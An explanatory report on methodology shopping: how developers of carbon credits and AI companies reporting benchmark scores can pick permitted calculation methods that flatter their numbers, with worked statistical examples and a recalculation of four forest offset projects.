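# Methodology shopping in carbon accounting and AI benchmark reporting

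## What methodology shopping is and where the choices lie

Methodology shopping is choosing among permitted calculation methods based on the number each one gives rather than how well it measures. It can occur wherever more than one method is permitted and the party that the result describes chooses which to use. A method is permitted if the rules allow that party to use it or, where there are no rules, if accepted practice does.

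In carbon accounting and artificial intelligence, those being measured have a good deal of freedom to choose how the measurement is done. The developer of a project that protects a forest can earn carbon credits, which are tradable certificates for one tonne of carbon dioxide each, and usually picks the method that determines how many. Artificial intelligence companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A company that releases a model often runs the tests itself and chooses the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

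### Fraud, error and honest selection

Methodology shopping differs from fraud in that the party follows the rules. A carbon project developer who invents tree measurements breaks the rules, as does an AI company that corrects its model's answers before scoring them. In methodology shopping, the inputs are true and the arithmetic is right, and an auditor who checks each step against the rulebook finds nothing to correct.

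Methodology shopping also differs from altering the thing measured, because the shopper changes the method and leaves the facts alone. The Carbon Offset Guide, an online handbook for credit buyers, describes projects that instead exploited a single method by changing the facts. They increased their production of HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas, because a flawed rule let them earn credits for destroying it.

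Random error falls outside the definition too, because it does not depend on the result. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run around a mean of 75%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A company that runs the test five times and publishes the average will report a score close to 75%. If it publishes the highest of the five instead, the reported score will be about 77.3% on average, even though nothing was wrong with any single run.

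Shopping is harder to distinguish from good judgment. Calyx Global's *Understanding carbon project methodologies* (2025), a guide from a firm that rates carbon credits, explains that carbon methods are intentionally flexible because one set of rules may have to work in both Brazil and Bangladesh, which have different ecosystems and different data. Verra, the largest certifier of voluntary credits, has approved a method called VM0006 for landscapes with small clearings scattered through the forest. A developer who picks VM0006 because the forest matches that description is choosing by fit, even if the method is also generous. Whether the choice was shopping depends on whether the developer would have kept the same method if another had given a better number.

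### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose five permitted methods, applied to the same facts, give 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 credits. Three separate claims could be made about methodology shopping here. The first is that permitted methods give different results, which anyone who can redo the calculation can check. The second is that parties end up with the favourable method, so in this example developers report 40 more often than they would if they chose without looking at the results. The third is that they chose the method because it was favourable.

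The second claim does not follow from the first, since developers might mostly report 12. Establishing it also takes more than one case, because a developer who picked a method at random would have a one-in-five chance of reporting 40. Even if every developer reported 40, the third claim would remain open, because the most generous method might also be the cheapest to apply or the one that consultants know best. Evidence on motive has to come from other sources, such as internal documents or what parties do when a rule change alters which method is most profitable.

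Writers on carbon markets often fail to separate the three claims. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, recalculated four forest projects under four approved methods. They found that the highest result for a project was on average more than 14 times the lowest, which is evidence for the first claim. Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group that funded the research, goes further and describes developers as selecting the most advantageous methodologies and then the most advantageous approaches within them. The briefing gives some evidence for the second claim, since developers' estimates of the carbon stored in their forests were 23% to 30% above the mean of the researchers' own estimates. Neither figure is evidence of why the developers chose as they did.

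### Choices in carbon accounting

To calculate credits, the developer sets a baseline, which is the emissions it assumes would have occurred without the project, and subtracts the emissions that did occur. The developer also deducts leakage, which is any increase in emissions that the project causes elsewhere, such as when loggers move from a protected forest to another one. The project must also be additional. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative's *Methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* defines this to mean that the activity would not have taken place without the added incentive of the credits. Over-crediting occurs when a project receives more credits than an independent estimate of its avoided emissions supports.

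Carbon Market Watch gives a simple baseline calculation. If a comparable region lost 1% of its forest each year, and the project covers 100,000 hectares that each hold 300 tonnes, the baseline is 1% × 100,000 × 300, or 300,000 tonnes a year. All three inputs involve choices, such as which region counts as comparable.

A developer first chooses a registry. Strictly, a registry is only the ledger of credits, but people in the market also use the word for the whole crediting programme, such as Verra or Gold Standard. According to the Carbon Offset Guide's *What are carbon crediting programs*, a programme approves standards, reviews projects against them with the help of outside auditors, and operates the ledger. *Integrating North American Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Patnaik and Conley, 2026) counts at least 24 government-run programmes and over a dozen independent ones. Not all of them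 are open to every project. California's programme accepts only projects in the United States that follow one of six methods, while several independent programmes operate worldwide.

Registries differ in their safeguards as well as their methods. A fire can release the carbon stored in trees, so most programmes hold back some credits as insurance, but they differ in how many they hold back and how long they guarantee the storage. The guarantee lasts as little as 10 years under some programmes and at least 100 under others, according to the Carbon Offset Guide. In June 2026, the trade publication Carbon Pulse covered a report warning that such differences could lead developers to choose the less demanding standards (*Fragmented carbon credit rules could let developers “shop around” for weaker safeguards*).

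The developer then selects a methodology, which prescribes how to calculate credits for one type of project. Several often exist for the same activity, within one registry or across registries. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) compared five for projects that distribute cleaner cookstoves. The four forest methodologies that West and colleagues examined use different models of deforestation. VM0006 and VM0009 generally take the rate of forest loss in a surrounding reference region and apply it in proportion to the project's area. Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer also maps deforestation risk, assigns the predicted losses to the riskiest places first, and counts only those that fall inside the project. A forest beside a new road could therefore have a much higher baseline under VM0007 than under VM0006, while a remote forest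 could have a much lower one.

Older versions of a methodology add to the choices. According to the Carbon Offset Guide, programmes generally let registered projects keep using an earlier version after an update, even though updates often correct flaws. The guide also warns buyers that developers may seek out programmes with more generous quantification methods.

A methodology also contains options. Under VM0007, a developer can project deforestation from either the past rate of loss or population growth, and the past rate can be an average or a fitted curve. The developer can also use any of several algorithms to produce the risk map. The rules restrict some of these choices. For instance, a curve based on past losses must fit the data to a stated standard, and the developer should prepare several risk maps and use the one that performs best in validation. Other options have no such test.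 VM0010, a method for changes in forest management, offers a historical baseline and a common-practice baseline, and Calyx Global notes that developers can choose whichever is more favourable.

The choice of baseline can double the number of credits a project earns. In a hypothetical case, a landowner's past logging caused 20,000 tonnes of emissions a year, while typical logging on neighbouring land would have caused 35,000. Under the project, emissions fall to 5,000. Leaving leakage aside, the historical baseline yields 15,000 credits a year and the common-practice baseline yields 30,000. The trees and the logging records are the same in both calculations. Buyers may not see the difference, because, as *Improving carbon credit markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) observes, credits traded as identical instruments often represent substantially different outcomes.

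The remaining choices matter mostly to companies and facilities that add up their own emissions, though default values also appear in project methods. Emissions rules often sort methods into tiers by level of detail. A low tier multiplies an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned, by a generic factor, and a high tier relies on data from the site itself. A related choice is between a default value, a fixed figure that the rules supply, and the party's own measurement. If the default for a type of gas compressor is 2 tonnes of methane a year and operators can use either figure, an operator that measures 3 at its own machines can report 2, and another that measures 1 can report 1. Both have followed the rules, but total reported emissions are too low.

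The GHG Protocol, which publishes some of the most widely used standards for corporate emissions, describes two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. A firm that uses 10,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 4,000 tonnes. If it holds wind-power certificates for all of that electricity, its market-based emissions can be zero. Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has required companies with such contracts to report both figures, but they can choose which one to headline.

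### Choices in an AI benchmark score

A benchmark score looks simpler, since it is usually a percentage of correct answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, describe it instead as the output of a chain of steps:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I is inference, in which the model m produces responses. E extracts an answer from each response and scores it, and A aggregates the results into one figure, S. The software that carries out these steps is called the harness. A change at any stage can change S even when m stays the same. In the audit, a single choice could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

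At the dataset stage, evaluators can differ in which version of a test they use and how much of it they run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 350 of the 477 would score 73.4% if the missing problems were excluded and 70% if they were counted as failures. Sometimes evaluators have no choice but to use a subset. Of the 47,910 questions reported for the SecBench benchmark, only 3,000 are public, and Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English.

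The next choice is the prompt, which may include worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and may or may not include an instruction to reason before answering. Prompts vary even for GPQA-Diamond, a plain test of four-option science questions. Epoch AI compared four software libraries for running it. The prompts in EleutherAI's library and OpenAI's simple-evals include an instruction to think step by step, but those in Groq's openbench and OpenAI's gpt-oss code do not.

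The same libraries have different defaults for sampling, which belongs to the inference stage. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and its default ranges from 0 in EleutherAI's library, for models reached over the internet, to 1.0 in the gpt-oss code. Evaluators also decide how long a response may be and how many attempts the model gets. With several attempts, they can report pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, or use majority voting (cons@k or maj@k), which scores only the most common answer. If a model gets a question right in three of ten attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other seven, it succeeds under pass@10 but fails under majority voting.

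Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also involve a choice of scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, context and retries. Some writers call this the harness as well. Epoch AI considers it reasonable to use a standard scaffold to compare models, or a leading commercial product to find out the most a model can do. Choosing a scaffold to suit the purpose is legitimate selection, but reporting whichever of the two scores is higher would be methodology shopping.

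Evaluators choose how to extract an answer from a model's response and how to score it. A strict program might accept an answer only in a prescribed place, while a lenient one searches the whole response. If a question has two correct options, a model that gives only one may get partial credit or none. Evaluators can also use likelihood scoring, which ignores generated text and counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither likelihood scoring nor scoring generated text is better in every case.

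Evaluators must also decide how to score responses that contain no readable answer. If a model gives 800 readable answers on a 1,000-question test and 600 of them are correct, it scores 75% when only readable answers count and 60% when all questions do. The method of averaging across tasks can also change the score. If a model scores 50% on a task with 900 questions and 90% on one with 100, its average is 54% when each question counts equally and 70% when each task does.

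Some of the largest shifts in the audit came from defects rather than from choices between permitted methods. For example, one setting cut off a model's output before it had produced any answer, which no evaluator would defend as a way to measure. The audit identifies four decisions with defensible alternatives: how to extract answers, how to handle invalid ones, whether to give partial credit, and whether to score likelihoods or generated text. These are closer to a carbon developer's choice of baseline.

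### Approved and tolerated methods

The two fields differ mainly in what "permitted" means. A carbon crediting programme approves its methodologies, and auditors check that each project has applied its methodology correctly. The approved methodologies are public, which is why West and colleagues could rebuild one project's baseline under several methods. Developers can also defend a generous number by pointing out that it comes from an approved methodology.

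Most benchmark settings have no such standing. A benchmark's creators can publish recommended settings, but a company that departs from them usually breaks no rule, and other researchers tolerate the result. The recommendations can also conflict. The paper that introduced CyberMetric, one of the audited benchmarks, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the script released with it in effect always takes the most probable next word, so either procedure could be called official. Berriche and colleagues recorded nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. An outsider may therefore have to find out which setting a company used before judging whether it picked the favourable one.

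## What theory predicts when the measured party picks the method

A party can inflate its number by reporting the highest of several results. The size of the inflation depends on how many methods are permitted and how much their results differ.

### The gain from taking the best of several methods

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper about a public ranking of chatbots, includes a short proof that picking the highest score inflates the result whatever the shape of the errors. Suppose a company obtains N independent scores for one model from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that any single score is x or lower. The highest score is x or lower only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the highest score is more likely than a single score to exceed x. Its average is therefore higher too, unless the scores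 do not vary. With ten scores, the highest has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of exceeding the median of the distribution.

Working out the size of the gain requires an assumption about the errors, and the usual one is that they follow a normal distribution. Let there be k permitted methods, each of which gives the true value plus an error. The errors have a standard deviation of s, and any two of them have a correlation of r, which is zero or positive. Each error then has two parts, one that all the methods share and one that is specific to the method. The shared part moves every result up or down together, so nobody can gain from it by switching methods. The specific part has a standard deviation of s·√(1 − r), and it alone determines which method comes out on top. This gives

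expected gain over the average method = c_k · s · √(1 − r)

where c_k is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two methods, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. After that it grows slowly and reaches only 2.51 at a hundred methods, so going from 10 methods to 100 adds about as much as going from 2 to 10.

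Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company can score a model under ten combinations of prompt and scoring rule, and that the scores are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1 points, above the expected score, so a model with an expected score of 75% gets a reported score of about 78.1%. If the correlation were 0.75, the gain would halve to about 1.5 points. Some correlation is likely in practice because all ten combinations use the same questions, and a set of questions that happens to suit the model raises its score under every prompt.

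Carbon methods can disagree by multiples, so it makes more sense to compare their results as ratios. Suppose seven permitted methods give results for one forest project, and the highest is 14 times the lowest, which is close to the average gap that West and colleagues found. If the results are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the highest is √14, or about 3.7, times the middle one, and the middle one is the same multiple of the lowest. If the middle method gives 100,000 credits, the lowest gives about 27,000 and the highest about 374,000.

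The gain from shopping can also be measured against choosing a method at random. If the seven results are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, developers who chose at random would receive about 143,000 credits on average. This is more than the middle method gives, because the largest values pull the average up. Shopping then yields 2.6 times as many credits as random choice and 3.7 times as many as the middle method.

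Both illustrations assume a symmetric spread, but real menus may be lopsided. The highest of k numbers can exceed their average by at most √(k − 1) standard deviations. For ten methods that is 3 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 under the normal formula. The gap reaches this limit when nine methods agree and the tenth gives a higher number, so a shopper can gain more from a single lenient method on an otherwise consistent list than the normal formula predicts. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) derives worst-case limits for selection from noisy estimates, which readers can use to cap the possible bias in advance.

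A similar problem arises in studies that estimate thousands of quantities and then look at the largest estimate. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) defines the bias as the expected difference between the largest estimate and the true mean of whichever quantity had that estimate. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it, but the paper acknowledges that nobody knows it in practice.

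Methodology shopping differs from that problem. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has probably picked a better model than average, even though the score overstates the model's quality. If it instead scores one model in ten ways and reports the best score, the model stays the same and the entire gain is inflation.

### Choosing between a default value and a measurement

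The best-of-k formula assumes that a party can see several noisy results of its own. It does not cover the choice between a default value and the party's own measurement. In that case, the shortfall in the total depends on how high the default is set.

Suppose the true emissions of a group of factories are spread evenly between 0 and 2 tonnes per unit of output, with an average of 1. The regulator sets a default of d. Each factory can measure its emissions for free and reports whichever figure is lower. The factories below d make up a share d/2 of the group, and they report their true emissions, which average d/2. The remaining share, 1 − d/2, reports d. If all factories produce the same amount, the reported average is

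(d/2) · (d/2) + (1 − d/2) · d = d − d²/4

| Default (tonnes) | Share of factories using it | Reported average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |

A default equal to the true average would give the right total if every factory had to use it. When factories can opt out, the cleaner half does, and the dirtier half reports 1 tonne per factory while emitting 1.5 on average, so reported emissions are 25% too low. Raising the default to 1.5 tonnes reduces the shortfall to about 6%. Raising it to 2, the dirtiest factory's level, eliminates the shortfall because no factory gains by using the default.

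Now suppose the default is 1.5 tonnes and measuring costs a factory as much as reporting an extra 0.5 tonnes would. Only factories that emit less than 1 tonne will measure. The rest will report the default, which overstates emissions for those below 1.5 tonnes and understates them for those above. These errors cancel exactly, so the reported average is the correct 1 tonne, even though half the factories have reported the default instead of their own emissions. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual reports are accurate.

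### How a punitive default makes parties reveal themselves

A default that is worse than average gives clean parties a reason to measure. *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) builds a tax around this incentive. Adverse selection happens when a pool gets worse because its best members leave. It usually harms a market. For example, when healthy people drop out of an insurance scheme, premiums rise for everyone who stays. The tax uses adverse selection to get firms to disclose their pollution.

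In their model, the government knows an industry's total emissions but not those of any single firm. A firm can pay to have its emissions certified and then pay tax on the certified amount. Otherwise it pays a default tax on its output, at a rate that reflects the average emissions of uncertified firms. Firms well below that average have the most to gain, so they certify first. This raises the average among the remaining firms, which the government can calculate by subtracting the certified emissions from the known total. The government then raises the default rate to match, which leads the next cleanest firms to certify. Economists call this process unravelling.

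For example, if measuring is free for the factories in the table, every factory below the first default of 1 certifies. The rest average 1.5, so the default rises to 1.5, then to 1.75 and 1.875, halving the gap to the dirtiest factory each time. Reported average emissions rise from 0.75 to 0.94 and then 0.98, approaching the true average of 1.

If certification costs money, the process stops before every factory has certified. Suppose certifying costs as much as the tax on 0.25 tonnes, so a factory does it only when its emissions are at least 0.25 tonnes below the default. The default then settles at 1.75 tonnes, and every factory below 1.5 tonnes certifies. The remaining quarter of factories are assigned the default, which equals their true average, so the reported total is still right. With the same certification cost and a fixed default of 1 tonne, the reported total would be more than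 20% too low.

This example holds each factory's output and emissions constant. In the full model, certified firms also cut their emissions, because each tonne they avoid lowers their tax, whereas a firm on the default saves nothing by polluting less. Production also shifts from dirty firms to clean ones. But more firms can certify than is good for society, because part of a firm's gain is a lower tax bill, which has no social benefit, while verification has a real cost. Cicala and colleagues conclude that the best policy charges firms a fee to certify, so that they do not pay for verification merely to reduce their taxes.

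Cicala and colleagues apply the model to methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where emissions are very uneven across sites. In a random sample they use, 15% of the sites produced 70% of the methane, and nearly a third had emissions too low to detect. They combine such measurements with production records to simulate the wells drilled in 2019, which they estimate will release 2.11 million tonnes of methane over eight years.

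A tax on output at the average emissions rate would cut the wells' total emissions by only 0.08 million tonnes, or about 4%. A tax on each well's own emissions would cut them by 1.70 million tonnes, or about 80%, according to the approximation used for most of the paper. Solving the model exactly, for one assumed distribution of drilling costs, gives a cut of 1.14 million tonnes, or 54%. The approximation overstates the effect because some wells leak so much that the tax would exceed the value of their output, and it in effect lets the number of such wells fall below zero. The estimated benefit to society is similar in both versions, at $1.27 billion and $1.20 billion, against $0.06 billion for the output tax. All of these figures have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the wells' total emissions alone runs from 1.12 to 4.21 million tonnes.

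Within a few rounds, the voluntary scheme would achieve most of what the emissions tax would. About 65% of sites would certify when the default was the overall average, and another 20% would after the government first raised it. The first round would achieve very little, because the sites that certify have little methane to cut and the dirty sites still pay the old rate. The first update would bring gains of about $300 million. A government that never raised the default would pay to verify 65% of the sites and get almost nothing in return. Cicala and colleagues put the cost of certification at no more than about $100,000 per site, against a gain of about $425,000, and expect nearly every site to certify eventually. They still report significant gains for methane in the April 2026 version of the paper.

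These are simulations of a tax that no government had applied to the wells. The mechanism also relies on conditions that many real schemes lack. The government must know total emissions from another source, such as air measurements, to work out what the uncertified firms emit. Each firm must have only one verified figure. If firms could choose among several measurement methods when they certify, the best-of-k gain would return, and the government would subtract too little from the total and set the default too high for everyone else.

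Firms must also be unable to avoid the default by selling elsewhere, but a tax on imports leaves foreign firms that option. A dirty foreign steelmaker that faces a high default can sell at home while cleaner producers export, which Cicala and colleagues call backfilling. In their simulation of steel trade between Brazil and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a well-designed scheme achieves nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax. A scheme that lets every foreign firm opt in does slightly worse than an ordinary border tax based on average emissions. They nonetheless think their design closely resembles the European Union's carbon border levy, which in draft form set defaults at mean emissions plus a mark-up.

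### When readers can discount the number

Regulators can change which methods are available. Buyers of carbon credits and readers of benchmark scores usually cannot, but they can try to allow for shopping when they interpret a number. Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond or other security chooses and pays the agencies that assess it.

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (2009) models an issuer that sees several ratings, discloses only the most favourable and then sells the asset at auction. Agencies largely agree on simple assets, so the issuer has little reason to shop, but once an asset is complex enough, their ratings differ more and shopping becomes profitable. In a column on the research, they explain that each agency's forecasts can be unbiased and that the bias comes from the issuer's selection. Issuers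 had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and Skreta and Veldkamp argue that inflated ratings appeared only shortly before the financial crisis because assets had become more complex.

The best-of-k formula shows why there is a threshold. Suppose an issuer is selling an asset worth $100 million to investors who take ratings at face value, and a second rating costs $300,000. If the agencies' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2% of the asset's value, the better of two ratings adds about $113,000 to the price on average, so a second rating is not worth buying. If the standard deviation is 2%, it adds about $1.13 million, and the second rating is worth buying even though the rules and the issuer's motives are the same. For carbon and AI, this implies that shopping should be more common where permitted methods give widely different results, and rare where they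 nearly agree.

Investors who know how the issuer chose a rating can correct for the choice. If they know that it picked the better of two ratings, and how much ratings for such assets usually vary, they can subtract 0.56 standard deviations and pay a fair price on average. Readers can correct a benchmark score in the same way if they know how many settings the company tried, how much the results varied and how correlated they were. The correction is simpler when one method always gives a higher result than the others by the same amount, because everyone who shops will choose that method and readers can subtract the known difference. A reader who has the results under every method doesn't need a correction and can compare the same method across parties.

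Discounting penalises parties that do not shop. Suppose readers assume that every AI company has reported the best of ten settings, as in the earlier illustration, and subtract 3.1 points from each score. A company that fixed its method in advance and measured 75% will get credit for only 71.9%. Unless it can prove that it fixed its method, its best response is to shop as well. Readers' scepticism can therefore make shopping more common even as it removes the benefit of shopping.

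Credible disclosure can discourage companies from choosing flattering methods, through the unravelling that Cicala and colleagues describe. They point out that firms in private markets offer warranties or submit to audits to distinguish themselves from worse competitors, and that buyers then think less of firms that do neither. Similarly, if readers assumed that any undisclosed setting was the most flattering one available, companies that had used a stricter setting would gain by publishing it. This works only if outsiders can verify the disclosure at a reasonable cost and actually draw the unfavourable conclusion when a company doesn't disclose its setting.

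### Why an average discount leaves rankings distorted

Readers who cannot see which methods each party could choose from might subtract the average amount of inflation from every number. This corrects the average but not the ranking, because every number falls by the same amount.

Suppose company A's model has a true score of 75% and company B's has a true score of 76%. A tries ten settings, B tries two, and each reports its best result. If the results are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, A will report 78.1% on average and B will report 77.1%. The average inflation is 2.1 points. Readers who subtract that from both scores will conclude that A's model deserves 76% and B's 75%, reversing the true order. To correct the scores, they would have to subtract 3.1 points from A and 1.1 from B, which requires knowing how many settings each company tried.

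The distortion is larger in the carbon illustration. Suppose results are lognormally distributed and vary as much as those of the seven forest methods did. A developer with seven methods to choose from would typically report 3.7 times the central value, compared with 1.7 times for a developer whose project qualified for only two. If both projects avoided the same emissions, the first developer would have more than twice as many credits to sell. A buyer who discounted all forest credits equally would still pay that developer more than twice as much, and investors would have a reason to favour projects with many applicable methods over projects that protect more carbon.

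Giving every party the same choice of methods does not fully solve the problem, because results may vary more across methods for one party than for another. If two companies each try ten settings and one company's model is twice as sensitive to the wording of prompts, that company's expected gain from picking the best result is twice as large.

### A test for shopping

The theory also suggests a way to test whether parties end up with favourable methods more often than they would by chance. For each case, an analyst calculates the result under every method the party could have used, ranks the methods from most to least favourable to the party, and notes the rank of the one it chose. If the choice has nothing to do with the results, every rank is equally likely, so with four methods the chosen one should come first in a quarter of cases. If parties are shopping for methods, it should come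 first more often than that.

Suppose an analyst finds 20 independent projects, each with four applicable methods. By chance, the chosen method would come first in about five of them. The probability of it coming first in 12 or more by chance is less than one in a thousand. Small samples are much less informative. With only four projects, the chosen method would come first in at least three about 5% of the time by chance.

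A skewed result can also arise from habit, because most developers use the same method. If consultants all learned method M first, and M happens to be the most generous, the chosen method will often give the highest result even though nobody compared the results. To test for this, the analyst can check whether developers choose M more often when it gives the highest result. Suppose they use M in 60 of 100 projects and it gives the highest result in 50. If habit explains the choice, they should use M about 60% of the time whether or not it gives the highest result. Rates of 80% when it does and 40% when it does not would mean that the choice varies with the result.

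Even that pattern could have an innocent cause. Each method applies only under certain conditions, and an analyst who includes a method that a project could not have used will get the ranks wrong. If those conditions are also related to the results, developers who choose a method purely because it fits will appear to be shopping. Comparing only the methods that formally apply helps, but one of them may still suit the site better than the others.

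The cost of each method can bias the test in either direction. If the most generous method is also the cheapest, the test will overstate how much shopping there was. If the most generous method requires expensive fieldwork, some developers who compared the results will settle for the method with the second-highest result, and the test will understate the shopping.

Differences in data and settings can create an apparent skew, with the party's method tending to rank high even if the party picked it at random. The party has its own records, while the analyst may have to estimate the results of the alternative methods from satellite images or public software. The party may also have chosen favourable options within its method, while the analyst runs the others with ordinary settings. To avoid this, the analyst should recalculate the chosen method with the same data and settings as the rest,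 and separately compare the party's own figure with that recalculation. For AI models this may be impossible, since outsiders often lack the company's prompts, its software or the exact model version it tested.

The sample can also be misleading, because it normally contains only projects that went ahead and scores that companies published. Suppose each developer chooses one of four methods at random, but a project is profitable only under the two most generous. Developers who chose one of the other two give up, so only the two most generous methods appear in the registry. Selection then inflates the registry's credits, even though no developer compared methods. To distinguish this from shopping, an analyst would need records of abandoned projects or unpublished scores.

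## Recalculating the same forest project under every permitted baseline

The baseline for a REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) project predicts how much forest would be cleared without the project, which nobody can observe. Researchers have recalculated a few of these projects under each of Verra's main methods for predicting that clearing.

### From a rate of forest loss to a number of credits

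The developer measures past forest loss, often over ten years, in a reference region that is supposed to face the same pressures as the project. In the earlier example, a loss of 1% a year across 100,000 hectares, at 300 tonnes per hectare, gave a baseline of 300,000 tonnes a year.

Suppose satellite images then show that people cleared 200 hectares in a year, which released 60,000 tonnes. On paper, the project has avoided 240,000 tonnes. The developer subtracts leakage, say 10%, which leaves 216,000. It also pays some credits into the buffer pool, Verra's insurance against fires and later logging. If the developer puts that risk at 15%, 32,400 credits go into the pool and it can sell the other 183,600. Leaving aside a further deduction for uncertainty, the formula is

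credits for sale = (baseline − observed emissions) × (1 − leakage rate) × (1 − buffer rate)

Credits vary more than baselines do, because the developer subtracts the same observed emissions from each baseline. The project could sell 413,100 credits if the reference region had lost 2% of its forest a year, but 22,950 if it had lost 0.3%. The higher baseline is less than 7 times the lower one but yields 18 times as many credits.

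### Seven baselines for each of four projects

West and colleagues first did their recalculation for the Berkeley Carbon Trading Project, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. They built seven baselines for each of four projects, each of which had used a different one of Verra's four main methods. Two baselines followed VM0006, with different settings for a discount that lowers predicted losses as forest becomes scarce. One followed VM0009. The other four came from running VM0007 and VM0015 with each of two algorithms for mapping deforestation risk, both from software that developers commonly use. One is a neural network, and the other, SimWeight, is a machine-learning tool that works by similarity.

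The table shows the deforestation that each baseline predicted over the project's first five years, in hectares.

| Baseline | Colombia (used VM0006) | Brazil (used VM0007) | DR Congo (used VM0009) | Peru (used VM0015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 6,428 | 3,199 | 30,544 | 17,056 |
| VM0006, first setting | 900 | 354 | 10,535 | 3,742 |
| VM0006, second setting | 840 | 311 | 10,020 | 3,518 |
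| VM0007, neural network | 1,955 | 8,713 | 23,970 | 2,843 |
| VM0007, SimWeight | 1,265 | 320 | 28,887 | 11,853 |
| VM0009 | 2,373 | 2,649 | 21,799 | 21,466 |
| VM0015, neural network | 1,953 | 8,362 | 23,901 | 2,843 |
| VM0015, SimWeight | 1,263 | 313 | 28,809 | 9,334 |

The average gap of more than 14 times comes from longer periods, which ended between 2017 and 2020, and is not close to the gap for any of the four projects. In Peru, the highest recreated baseline was 77,943 hectares, 25 times the lowest, which was 3,092 hectares. The highest was 24 times the lowest in Brazil, but only about 5 times in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 3 times in Colombia.

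In Brazil, most of the range came from the choice of mapping algorithm. Under VM0007, the neural network predicted 27 times as much deforestation as SimWeight, with the same reference region and past rate of loss. With the same algorithm, predictions under VM0007 and VM0015 differed by less than 5%. In Peru, SimWeight gave the higher prediction under VM0007, about four times the neural network's. A developer who wanted the higher number would therefore have had to run both algorithms, and a buyer could not correct for the choice by subtracting a fixed amount.

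VM0009 gave the highest five-year figure in Peru. It fits an S-shaped curve to past deforestation and extends it into the future. Such a curve steepens in its early part, so a project that starts there gets a fast-growing baseline. VM0006 is more cautious because it requires the developer to use the lower end of the forecast's 95% confidence interval when past losses trend upwards. It gave the lowest baseline in three of the four projects, although West and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how they interpreted its unclear instructions on regression.

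The methods also differ in how closely the reference region must resemble the project. VM0006 and VM0015 generally allow a difference of 10% in features such as slope and elevation, and VM0007 allows 20% or 30%. VM0009 sets no numerical limit, and the Congolese project used a reference region about 650 kilometres away that was apparently more populated and closer to major markets. West and colleagues substituted a nearby area because the original did not meet the other methods' rules. For the other three projects, they kept the developers' reference regions. Their seven baselines therefore don't show the effect of choosing a different reference region, which is one of the most important choices a developer makes.

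In another respect, the range may overstate developers' choice. Under VM0007 and VM0015, developers have to use their most accurate risk map, so each project should be able to use only one of the two algorithms. But developers decide which maps to prepare, and the required accuracy is low. Accuracy is usually measured by the Figure of Merit, which ranges from 0% when predicted and actual clearing do not overlap to 100% when they match exactly. Early versions of both methods required at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions based the minimum on how much of the region had changed. West's earlier review of nine projects found that the best scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%, yet all nine had passed validation.

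### Whether developers had picked the favourable method

Over the full periods, 23 of the 28 recreated baselines were lower than the official ones, as one would expect if developers favoured high numbers. But choosing among the four methods cannot fully explain this, because in Colombia and the Democratic Republic of Congo the official baseline was higher than all seven alternatives.

The five-year figures allow a rough version of the ranking test from the previous section. When each method is ranked by its higher result, the developer's own method comes first in Brazil, third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Peru, and last in Colombia. It comes first in one case out of four, the rate expected by chance. The Colombian developer used VM0006, which gave a recreated baseline of at most 900 hectares, although VM0009 could have given 2,373. The project's official baseline was still seven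 times the VM0006 maximum.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, cite the four-project study as evidence that projects select methods that produce higher estimates. The high official baselines are consistent with this claim, but the ranking of the methods is not. The excess seems to come at least partly from choices made within each method. West and colleagues also blame differences in forest data and unclear instructions, and neither explanation requires that a developer compared results. The Congolese comparison is even weaker because the project did not report its predicted deforestation, so the researchers had to infer it from the emission reductions the project claimed.

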